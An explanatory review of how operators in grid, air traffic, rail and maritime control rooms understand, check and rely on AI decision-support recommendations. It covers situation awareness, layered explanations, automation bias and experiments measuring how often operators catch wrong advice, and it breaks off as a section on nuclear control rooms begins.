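# What operators need to see, understand and control in safety-critical AI decision support

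## What does an operator do when an AI system gives advice?

A decision support system is a computer system that predicts, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision or at least supervises its execution. Control rooms, cockpits and hospital wards use such systems, and a growing number of these systems rely on AI. The operator is the trained controller, dispatcher, pilot, nurse or physician who decides or supervises with the system's help. Their work is safety-critical when a wrong or late action can injure or kill people or cut them off from a service they depend on. Operator and system exchange information and commands through the interface, which consists of displays, alarms, explanations and controls. Operators seldom have time to redo the calculation behind a recommendation, so the design of the interface largely determines what they can know about the advice and do with it.

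### An overloaded line

Grid operators run high-voltage electricity networks from control rooms, where they steer power flows, fit in maintenance and try to prevent blackouts. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2022) describes the job from inside RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. The operators, highly trained engineers, supervise dozens of screens. To fix a problem, they mostly work out a remedy by hand, check it in a simulation tool, and use experience to judge which remedies are worth trying. Learning a different system can take an operator months.

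The problem grid operators face most often is congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer carries more power than its limits allow. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and if nobody reduces the load, protective equipment disconnects it. The power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of such failures can black out a region.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, describes the usual remedies. The most common is to reroute power by changing how lines connect at a substation. The new arrangement must still meet the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. If rerouting is not enough, operators use redispatch, which means having a power plant or wind farm produce less. Redispatch costs money and requires lengthy communication with outside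 companies. In a critical situation, operators may also temporarily give up some backup capacity and watch the grid closely until they can restore that capacity.

AI comes in when the operator has to find a remedy. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which brings together researchers and companies from power, rail and air traffic, presents a prototype screen for an assistant to grid operators. Its four panels show the live grid, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In the example, one alert warns that line 7, between nodes 5 and 10, is "overloaded by 112%". Another warns that line 12, which by the same labelling runs between nodes 9 and 10, would be at risk if one more element failed. The assistant suggests either switching substation 5 to a different scheme or reducing generator 2 by 3 megawatts.

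The operator can accept either remedy, change it or refuse both. First, the operator has to work out whether the equipment at substation 5 can switch now or needs to cool down after an earlier operation, whether power leaving line 7 will end up on line 12, which is already in trouble, and whether a reduction at the generator will take effect soon enough. The assistant's calculation may have covered all of these questions or none of them, and the operator can't tell which from the two lines of text in the recommendations panel.

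*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes how an operator and an AI system could respond when a piece of equipment fails without warning. The design is based on sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud in the control room. The system detects the failure and the breach of safety limits, and signals the urgency. The operator identifies the problem, decides that it cannot wait, and looks at the remedies already on file. Those remedies allow for only one failure, so the operator asks for a new calculation to check whether they would work with two elements out. The calculation uses the latest data and is restricted to one region and to five minutes. The system computes options within those limits and shows their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

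That sequence is a proposal for future tools. TenneT already has an assistant in its control room, GridOptions, which is one of the first of its kind. It recommends remedies for congestion up to 24 hours ahead, and information flows only from the system to the operator.

### Informing, recommending, acting

How much of the work the system takes over varies a good deal, and the operator's task changes with it.

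A system that only informs the operator detects an anomaly, forecasts a load or raises an alarm. The operator still has to work out what the alarm means and what to do about it. Much of the difficulty is in sorting the information. Marot and colleagues describe operators with plenty of information on their screens but little guidance on which of it calls for action.

When an AI system recommends a solution, the operator judges it instead of composing one. This is less work when the advice is good, but it takes a different skill, closer to reviewing a colleague's plan than to making one. The AI can also check the operator's solution. Mussi and colleagues report that in one arrangement railway companies are exploring, a dispatcher proposes a new schedule for delayed trains and the AI assistant checks it. The dispatcher in turn checks the assistant's proposals against priorities and local facts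 that the assistant has no data on.

A system that acts under supervision carries out its own decisions. A highly automated rescheduling system for trains would monitor the tracks, detect a conflict, choose a remedy and execute it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the delay that triggers a change. In air traffic control, human supervisors now divide airspace into sectors alone, but this job could also be automated to different degrees. At the lower degrees, the supervisor evaluates and adjusts the system's recommendations. At a higher degree, called "management by consent", the system acts once a person approves. At the highest, the person can only revise what the system has already put in place. Mussi and colleagues concede that how far anyone can oversee a system at the highest degree is an open question, whatever oversight the law may require.

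In practice, these degrees overlap. If a recommendation reaches the operator just before the last moment when a decision can still take effect, the operator can do little except approve it, so a system that officially only recommends has effectively acted.

### Situation awareness and the mental model

The operator has to know what is going on, whatever the degree of automation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

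For the overloaded line, the first level is reading the load on line 7 and the positions of the breakers. The second is understanding that the line will soon disconnect and that the neighbouring line has no spare capacity. The third is predicting where the power will flow after a switch at substation 5, or how much load the evening peak will add. A person can do well at one level and fail at the next. For example, "overloaded by 112%" literally means that the line carries more than twice its limit. An operator might easily read the figure correctly but take it to mean 112% of the limit, a much milder overload, and so misunderstand the situation.

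*Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research* (2025) traces a disagreement between researchers who place this awareness in an individual and others who think it emerges from a whole system of people and equipment. The second view suits a control room, where several people each know part of the situation. But one person accepts or refuses the recommendation, so that person's awareness is what matters for the decision.

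Situation awareness concerns the present and must be constantly updated. It draws on a longer-lasting mental model, a person's internal picture of how a thing works, which they use to predict what it will do. A grid operator has a mental model of the grid and, when working with an AI assistant, also needs one of the assistant that covers what it does well, where it fails and how it tends to behave. An operator who wrongly believes that the assistant accounts for planned maintenance will misjudge its advice, however carefully they read the screen. The National Academies expect such errors to become more common, because a system that keeps learning can change its behaviour after the operator has finished training on it.

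### Why people who only monitor lose track

Human factors research has found that relieving people of routine work does not leave them more attention for watching. Mussi and colleagues write that vigilance drops quickly and fatigue grows in a passive supervisory role, and that over longer periods people lose the skills they do not use. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop", meaning slow to notice that something has gone wrong and then badly placed to take over.

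Part of the explanation is that acting keeps operators informed. An operator who switches a line expects a certain change in the flows and checks whether it happens. Each action tests the operator's mental model a little and refreshes their sense of the situation. Someone who watches a system do the switching has no such reason to check a particular number at a particular time. In comments on a draft of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, Endsley similarly attributed people being out of the loop to low vigilance and a lack of active engagement.

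Automation usually handles the ordinary cases and leaves the unusual ones to people, so operators have to step in on the hardest cases with little recent practice. Marot and colleagues conclude that operators of an automated grid should be more skilled than before and have a lighter workload, and they recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to maintain those skills.

### How much does situation awareness matter for performance?

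Designers often try to improve situation awareness on the assumption that better decisions will follow. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies from 2000 to 2024. It found a moderate association between better situation awareness and better task performance, which gives the assumption some support. Of the seven factors it related to situation awareness, the type of task had the strongest association, so results from one kind of work may not apply to another.

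Bakdash and colleagues (2021) were more sceptical in an earlier meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness and performance may be unrelated in some settings. They conclude that interventions that raise awareness may not improve performance meaningfully.

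The two meta-analyses' conclusions are probably closer than they sound, since researchers commonly call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate. The correlation also doesn't show that awareness caused the better performance, because skilled people may both be more aware and perform better. Operators do need some awareness, since they can't judge a recommendation if they have no idea what is happening, and neither meta-analysis contradicts this. But a new display that raises scores on an awareness test may not improve decisions, so evaluators have to measure the decisions as well.

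### Showing and explaining

The National Academies distinguish two ways an interface can help an operator understand an AI system. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of their situation awareness. In the grid example, the screen might show which lines the assistant is monitoring, whether its calculation has finished, and what load it predicts for line 12 after the switch. Explainability is the system's capacity to give the reasons or factors behind an output, mostly after the fact. For example, the assistant might explain why it suggested substation 5 and left out substation 9.

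The National Academies' committee thinks that real-time displays matter more when time is short. An operator has little attention to spare for a long explanation while a power line is heating up, and will decide mainly from what the display shows at that moment. Explanations can still help later. An operator who reviews them after the event builds a better mental model, which improves their situation awareness the next time. When there is enough time, as when planning tomorrow's grid, both displays and explanations can directly inform the decision.

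The committee presents this as its opinion and records a dissenting view. Some researchers argue that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to evaluate an AI system in real time by any means, including displays, so they have to gain their understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. This objection is stronger against a display that adds ten more numbers to a crowded screen than against one that replaces a calculation the operator would otherwise do in their head, such as the load on line 12 after the switch.

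### Two ways to get it wrong

Even an operator with a good display has to decide how far to rely on the system's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough against other evidence. Koster distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. Errors of omission are easy to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. A system that is nearly always right encourages both errors, because operators who check it almost never find a mistake.

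The opposite failure is to reject correct advice, which can look like prudence to an observer. An operator who distrusts the assistant may refuse a sound switching plan, spend the remaining minutes building another by hand, and end up paying for an unnecessary redispatch.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often an operator agrees with the system is a poor measure of this. Suppose an assistant makes a hundred recommendations and ninety-five are right. An operator who accepts all hundred looks faultless for long stretches but carries out all five mistakes. An operator who rejects twenty may have caught all five mistakes while losing fifteen good recommendations, or may have caught none. Making operators generally more trusting or more suspicious only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, operators need a way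 to tell wrong recommendations from right ones while there is still time to act.

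## What must an operator know about a recommendation, and when?

An operator needs to know more than the recommended action to judge whether a recommendation is right. The US Army Research Laboratory, which studies how soldiers supervise robots and planning software, published one list of what else to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this information into three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Researchers usually call this the SAT model.

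The first level covers the system's goal, its current state and its proposed action. The second covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints it took into account. The third covers the projected outcome, the plan's chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information, so a designer can show one without another. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for an operator to decide.

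### A turn of ten degrees

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft en route at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose aircraft A and B are both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths and will pass 2 miles apart in five minutes. A decision support system recommends turning A ten degrees to the right.

The display shows goals and intent by giving the instruction, the point at which A should return to its planned route, and the aim of the manoeuvre. The aim matters because "keep A and B apart" and "keep A and B apart with the least delay" can lead to different advice. A controller worried about a crowded sector further along the route may have a different aim.

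The reasoning would explain why the system chose A and why it chose a turn. It may have ruled out a climb because another aircraft is 1,000 feet above, and ruled out turning B because the military zone on that side is closed. But the controller may have just heard by telephone that the military has reopened the zone. If the display names the constraint, the controller can see that it no longer applies and consider turning B. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of correction, in which an operator who has intelligence reports that the software lacks tells it to drop one of its three constraints. An operator who saw only the plan could not know that a better one existed.

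The system's projected outcome is that A and B will now pass 6 miles apart, which satisfies the rule. But the pilot may start the turn late and the wind forecast may be slightly wrong, so the plausible range is 4.5 to 7.5 miles. A controller who sees only "6 miles" will probably accept the advice. The range shows that the aircraft could still come too close, so a controller who sees it may order a sharper turn. The projection should also show how much delay the turn adds and whether it puts A in the way of a third aircraft.

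Uncertainty is hard to display well. Chen and colleagues reviewed the research in their 2014 report and found it "anything but clear" on the best method. People misread probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it improves the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. The report recommends ranges instead of single probabilities, graphics instead of numbers, and special training in reading them. Even then, the extra information may not help. In a robot experiment that the 2018 paper describes, marking uncertainty on the display brought no further benefit.

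This information is meant to help operators judge how much to trust the system, not to increase their trust. If the display shows that the system's forecasts are poor in strong winds, the controller should trust it less on a windy day.

### What controllers ask for

The SAT model lists what an interface could show, but controllers want only part of it during live work. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) reports three days of simulations in which Spanish controllers handled recorded traffic from two high-altitude sectors of Madrid's airspace. A prototype predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and proposed ways to resolve them. The researchers collected the controllers' views through observation, questionnaires and debriefings.

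The controllers said they would hide most of the columns on the display. They would keep the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point, the best solution, and the point or time at which the aircraft should return to its planned route. In the example above, they would see the turn and what will happen to A and B, but nothing about the military zone. They thought more information would not have changed their understanding, since they had little time and could read the traffic from experience. Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing a solution's effect in advance is more valuable to users than an explanation of the solution.

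*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, who had 7.8 years of experience on average. In video sessions of two to three and a half hours, the researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The controllers then said whether they would need an explanation to pursue each of 11 possible goals, such as checking safety or writing a report.

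Seven of the eight controllers needed no explanation when the advice matched their own plan. The eighth wanted one available on demand, for conflicts that left time to read it. When they disagreed with the advice, only half said they needed an explanation. Demand was highest for paperwork and communication, with all eight wanting explanations for writing reports and seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Yet the controllers ranked these two goals as least important and safety as most important. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant with so few people, but they are a reason not to treat demand for an explanation as a measure of its value for safety.

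Controllers reasonably skip the explanation to save time when they agree with the system, but both may have overlooked the same third aircraft or relied on the same faulty radar track. Controllers also have to form their own plan before they can tell that the advice matches it, and someone who reads the advice first may simply find it obvious. Even when the operator seems to agree, the system should therefore show the projected outcome as well as the action, since the outcome could reveal the third aircraft at a glance.

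Explanations also did little for controllers who doubted the system. Five of the eight called them unnecessary in that case, and one said that a person who distrusts the system will be sceptical of any explanation it gives. A good record may do more to build trust. Valle and colleagues report that the staff who plan traffic flows already trust an algorithm that assigns delays to flights because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

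### Evidence from other workplaces

The German Aerospace Center reviewed published research on users' needs to prepare for AI assistants in cockpits and control towers. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) started from 521 records and analysed 48 publications from 1980 to 2022. They did not interview operators.

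Theis and colleagues found that developers need to know how a model works internally, whereas its users mainly want to know why it produced a particular result, explained in the terms of their own profession. People understand such reasons best when they compare the result with an alternative. An air traffic controller would want to know why the system chose to turn aircraft A instead of having it climb, and a list of everything that influenced the calculation would not answer that. Theis and colleagues also say that most techniques for explaining a single output give far more detail than users need.

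Research on train dispatchers is scarce. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched for studies from all kinds of control rooms, with a special interest in railways, and included 81. Of the 25 recent studies they analysed in depth, 20 dealt with situation awareness and seven with explainability. Only two concerned railways, and just one of those addressed explainability. Eight of the 25 involved users in assessing a system, and three more in both design and assessment. Designers of a dispatcher's assistant therefore have to borrow most of their ideas from other industries and should check them with dispatchers before relying on them.

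Operators who supervise a ship from shore have different needs again. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. Remote operators may have to take control when the system cannot resolve a situation, so they need early warning that it is approaching its limits. They also lack what mariners call ship sense, because they can't feel the vessel move or look out of the window. The interface has to make up for some of this with camera views, the predicted distance and time of the closest approach to other ships, and an indication of how reliable the sensors and the communication link are. If the system recommends a manoeuvre, the operator also needs to know which collision-avoidance rule it is applying.

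One person can absorb only so much of this information. Under one proposal, a single operator would supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. Zhang and colleagues doubt that current interfaces let an operator monitor even one uncrewed ship well. An operator returning to a ship after fifty minutes would need a summary of what has changed before any explanation of what the system now recommends.

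### Explanations in layers

The time an operator has to read varies widely, so a designer can divide an explanation into layers. The operator sees the shortest version first and opens more when there is time. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain, where arrivals and departures share a single runway.

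The assistant recommends the order in which aircraft should use the runway. A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. An optimisation program combines these estimates with taxi times and other data, and searches for the order in which the last aircraft will finish soonest. The order can change between runs, for instance because an arriving aircraft slows down or a departing one starts its engines. Fixed rules then produce the text that explains the change.

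Venditti and colleagues adapted a six-layer scheme for military command systems, in which the summary takes about ten seconds to absorb and the full data more than an hour. They reduced it to four layers, partly because of feedback from controllers, and set a target reading time for each. An overview of expected traffic should take less than five seconds. The new sequence and a short explanation, which appears when a controller holds the pointer over an aircraft's place in the queue, should take less than ten. A click opens the data and steps behind the change, which should take less than a minute. A log of every change, for review after the shift, should take one to five minutes. The design also follows guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, whose definition of explainability includes detail and timing.

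Suppose two aircraft swap places because one has slowed down. The short text for the new leader gives its expected runway time and how many minutes ahead of the other aircraft that is. The short text for the aircraft now in second place gives its runway time and names the new leader. The controller sees the consequence of the swap at once, but has to click to learn that a change of speed caused it. In terms of the SAT model, the short text contains mostly the projected outcome, and most of the reasoning appears only after a click.

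This matches what the Spanish controllers asked for in the simulations. But if the assistant has misjudged an aircraft's speed, the short text will look the same as usual, and nothing will prompt the controller to click. If the text also gave the cause in two or three words, such as "A slowed down", the controller could read it in about a second and check it against the radar.

Venditti and colleagues published the design after controllers had tried only simple prototypes in early sessions. The controllers' comments helped the team remove unneeded layers, but the sessions don't establish whether the remaining layers help a controller notice a bad sequence.

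### Time, phase and expertise

People with more time to decide do not always want more explanation. Valle and colleagues also tested a tool for planners who decide a day in advance which flights to delay so that no sector is overloaded. It could show every step of the calculation and a decision tree for each flight. The planners found this too much for normal work but thought it would help in training and in certifying the tool. They plan by sector, and they lacked a view of the effect on each one. They wanted the totals first, with the option of tracing a solution down to individual flights.

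The need for explanation also depends on the phase of work. All eight controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues said that explanations had been very important in their training. For live traffic, their suggestions included a "Why?" button, a way to switch explanations off, and messages made up of keywords. For later reviews, they preferred more detail and a replay of the traffic. Theis and colleagues likewise advise giving explanations when the workload is low. That advice suits general lessons about the system, but an explanation that could change a decision has to come before it. One controller wanted the explanation at least two to three minutes before the conflict alert.

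When explanations are available only on demand, people press the "Why?" button only if they already suspect something, so operators prone to automation bias will seldom press it. The system should therefore show some facts without a request, such as a range of outcomes that extends past a safety limit, or advice that differs from its recent advice in a similar case.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the system should choose how much to explain. It would estimate the operator's workload from signs such as slow responses, then use this estimate and the current risk to decide whether to show an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, the alternatives or instructions for an emergency takeover. This could save a busy operator a lot of reading. But if the estimate is wrong, the system could hide the reasons from an operator who needs them, and operators would have to learn when and why the display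 changes.

What an operator needs to know can also depend on their expertise. In the thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) draws on published research and workshops with interface designers to propose matching explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. The thesis describes a gap between newer professionals, who know more about AI than about their field, and older ones, for whom the reverse is true. A trainee controller may need to learn why a turn works better than a climb. An experienced controller can see that on the radar and is more likely to need to know in what conditions the system's forecasts go wrong. Theis and colleagues cite research in which causal information helped people in unfamiliar situations but made those with prior experience less confident and less accurate.

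### Why asking operators is not enough

Most of this evidence comes from operators' own accounts or from literature reviews. Interviews are a good way to learn which words operators use, what they already know, when they are too busy to read and which information is irrelevant to their work. Fennedy and colleagues mention an earlier project in which controllers criticised explanations of predicted take-off delays because the factors shown had little operational relevance. A designer would have struggled to discover this without asking the controllers.

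Interviews are much weaker evidence about which display leads to better decisions. The eight controllers were judging an imaginary system, so none of them had to catch a wrong recommendation under pressure. People also can't ask for protection against mistakes they don't know they make. A controller who has accepted faulty advice without noticing will sincerely report that the display gave enough information. The preference for outcomes over reasons could reflect expertise or a habit of trusting the system, and we can't tell which from a debriefing.

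Acceptance can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Theis and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept an AI system if they know that friends, colleagues or experts trust it. A display showing "90% of your colleagues follow this advice" might therefore raise acceptance of both good and bad recommendations.

The reviews have these problems too because the studies they cover do. Zhang and colleagues repeat another researcher's complaint that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on subjective experience and amount to "unvalidated guidance". They also report that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Only a test with both right and wrong advice can show whether a display improves decisions. The table combines the proposals above into a design that could be tested this way.

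| Moment | What to show | How to show it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: training and briefing | The system's goals, how it reasons, and its known limits and failures | In detail, with no live traffic to handle | Simulation debriefings (Valle and colleagues); literature review (Theis and colleagues) |
| During: seconds to a few minutes | The proposed action, the time left, and the projected outcome with its range | Always visible on the main screen, in keywords or simple graphics | SAT model (Chen and colleagues); simulation debriefings (Valle and colleagues) |
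| During: when there is time to check | The deciding constraint, and why the system rejected the obvious alternative | One click away, with a few words of the reason already in view | Prototype design (Venditti and colleagues); literature review (Theis and colleagues) |
| After: reports and review | A log of the advice and its changes, the data behind them, and the operator's own reasons | As a replay with pictures of the traffic | Interviews (Fennedy and colleagues); prototype design (Venditti and colleagues) |

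## Does showing the system's reasoning improve decisions?

Dozens of experiments have compared a plain display with a more transparent one, which usually adds some of the system's reasoning. People often understand the system better with the more transparent display, and they tend to accept more of its good advice. The evidence that they also catch more of its bad advice is much weaker.

### What people understand

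*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on safety-critical work, selected from 1,575 papers. About half of the experiments were military. In six experiments, participants responded to proposals, such as which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. In five they supervised automation and could step in, and in six they only watched. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only watched.

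The results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one experiment, participants using the fuller display scored higher when researchers froze the simulation and asked them what was happening, but they did not rate their own awareness any higher.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system that automatically steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. To decide what the display should show, van de Merwe had observed and interviewed 11 navigators and held workshops with five (*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*). In the test, the navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning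 and input data.

The navigators had better situation awareness with the fuller displays, and their workload did not increase. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but not with the fuller displays. However, the navigators needed more time to understand the system's plan when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution in time-critical work. The extra time may matter less to a navigator in open water, who may have several minutes to spare, than to a controller responding to a conflict alert.

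The experiment measured task performance as the time navigators took to understand the plan, so its results don't show whether the navigators would have caught a bad one.

### Measuring reliance

To measure the decisions themselves, researchers use signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise. When an operator can only accept or reject a recommendation, two proportions describe everything they did:

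- Hit rate: H = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations
- Correct rejection rate: R = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

The share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts is F = 1 − R. Two further measures combine H and F:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. Sensitivity is zero if the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as they get better at telling the two apart. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

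Suppose an assistant makes 200 recommendations, 150 right and 50 wrong. With the current display, operators accept 90% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones. The table compares that display with two hypothetical redesigns.

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 150) | Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | Wrong advice accepted | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 135 (90%) | 30 (60%) | 20 | 82.5% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
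| Redesign A | 144 (96%) | 30 (60%) | 20 | 87% | 2.00 | −0.75 |
| Redesign B | 135 (90%) | 39 (78%) | 11 | 87% | 2.05 | −0.25 |

Redesign A raises accuracy from 82.5% to 87% and sensitivity (d′) by almost a third, but operators still accept the same 20 wrong recommendations. Redesign B reaches the same accuracy, and almost the same sensitivity, by helping operators catch nine more errors. If refusing good advice causes a few minutes' delay and accepting bad advice can put two aircraft on a collision course, B is much safer. Neither accuracy alone nor d′ alone would show this difference. The bias measure does, but the correct rejection rate is the plainest measure to report.

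### Two hundred missions

A real experiment had results much like those of redesign A. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates each complete 200 missions, half with a low-transparency display and half with a high-transparency one. In each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, based on how soon each would reach a search area, how hard it would be to discover and how little fuel it would use. The weights on these three capabilities varied from mission to mission, and rain and other conditions along a vehicle's path could change its scores.

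An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. It was wrong in 25% of missions because it left out a relevant condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both. The students knew it was imperfect and learned after each mission whether it had been right.

The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each capability. The high-transparency display also marked which vehicle the Recommender considered better on each. Three bar graphs showed the conditions it had taken into account, how much it had added or subtracted for them, and the resulting scores. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map. The screen therefore showed evidence of every error. In a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was right, the researchers also planted a harmless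 error, so that students could not just reject the advice whenever they found a mistake.

Among the 64 students who saw no confidence labels, the hit rate rose from 85% to 91% with high transparency, while the correct rejection rate hardly changed, from 72% to 73%. Sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and bias went from −0.23 to −0.40, meaning the students were more inclined to accept the advice. Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average, down from 11.9. The students also reported slightly less workload and more trust.

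In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was wrong 25 times. Students accepted about seven of those wrong recommendations with either display. With 131 participants, the study would probably have detected a large improvement.

The layout of the display may explain part of this. When the advice is right, the bars usually agree with it, and a student can confirm it at a glance. To catch an overlooked condition, the student has to compare the graph with the map and notice that a symbol is missing. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The experiment did not record where the students looked, so it does not directly support either explanation.

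In the practice missions, which gave no advice, the students chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds. Their accuracy, calculated from the hit and correct rejection rates, was about 82% with the low-transparency display and about 87% with the high-transparency display. The comparison is rough because each student had only 20 practice missions and was still learning. But a bare recommendation seems to have saved time without improving the choices, which raises the question of whether a display needs a recommendation at all.

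### Why confidence labels did not help

The other 67 students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the Recommender was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and each appeared in half of the missions. They had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although they could have helped students decide which recommendations to check more carefully.

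The confidence labels changed how willing the students were to accept advice, but did not significantly change how well they could tell good advice from bad (measured by d′). When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 87% of the right ones. When it was "highly confident", they rejected 64% of the wrong ones and accepted 91% of the right ones.

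In each block of 100 missions, students accepted about five of the 20 wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and about two of the five labelled "highly confident". The total, about seven of 25, was the same as in the group without labels, so the two effects cancelled out.

A label indicates how likely an error is, but not where to look for it. The students spent longer on low-confidence missions and caught a larger share of the errors there, but they also refused more of the good advice. Rejecting all low-confidence advice wouldn't have solved the problem, since 60% of it was right. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Confidence information did reduce automation bias there, but low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could gain a good deal just by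 doing the opposite.

The display designed for high transparency did not change this pattern either. The researchers had expected low-confidence labels to prompt students to check the bar graphs at the right moments, but they found no sign that the labels and graphs worked better together. They leave open whether labels would help operators who have other tasks at the same time and must choose what to check.

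Confidence percentages did no better in a ship-navigation task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave half of 56 students a confidence figure with each recommended turn. Students with the figures accepted 61% of the wrong recommendations and students without them accepted 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures were not very informative, though, because they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's real accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. Students could not tell, for example, that advice marked "75%" was never wrong.

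### When do people catch more errors?

Correct rejections sometimes rise or fall. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes an experiment with uninhabited vehicles in which a fuller display improved both hits and correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another, from 2021, in which correct rejections and sensitivity both fell.

Whether transparency helps seems to depend on how often the system is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied the Recommender's reliability and how much information the display showed. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' account of the results, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People who expect the advice to be right probably look less closely at the reasons for it. This is a problem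 for safety-critical work, where an organisation would normally refuse to install a system that is often wrong.

People can trust a system more without checking its advice any better. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants who received an explanation of the aid trusted it more than those who did not (5.49 versus 5.03 on a seven-point scale). Participants followed wrong advice 71% of the time overall, and the explanation made no difference to this rate.

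An explanation given before the work starts may help more. Wickens and colleagues found that students often refused an aid's advice to turn a ship left, because the collision rules they had learned favoured turning right and passing behind the other vessel. Pharmer and colleagues then changed the aid to take those rules into account, and told 72 new students that it did. Acceptance of correct advice to turn left rose from 48% to 61%, and acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%.

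This result suggests that training can give operators part of the mental model they need, without adding anything to read during the task. The evidence is weak, however, because the comparison was between separate studies, the aid changed along with the instructions, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

### Nuclear control rooms

Operators of complex plants often supervise automation that is already acting, with no separate recommendation to accept or reject. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator that reproduces a full nuclear control room.

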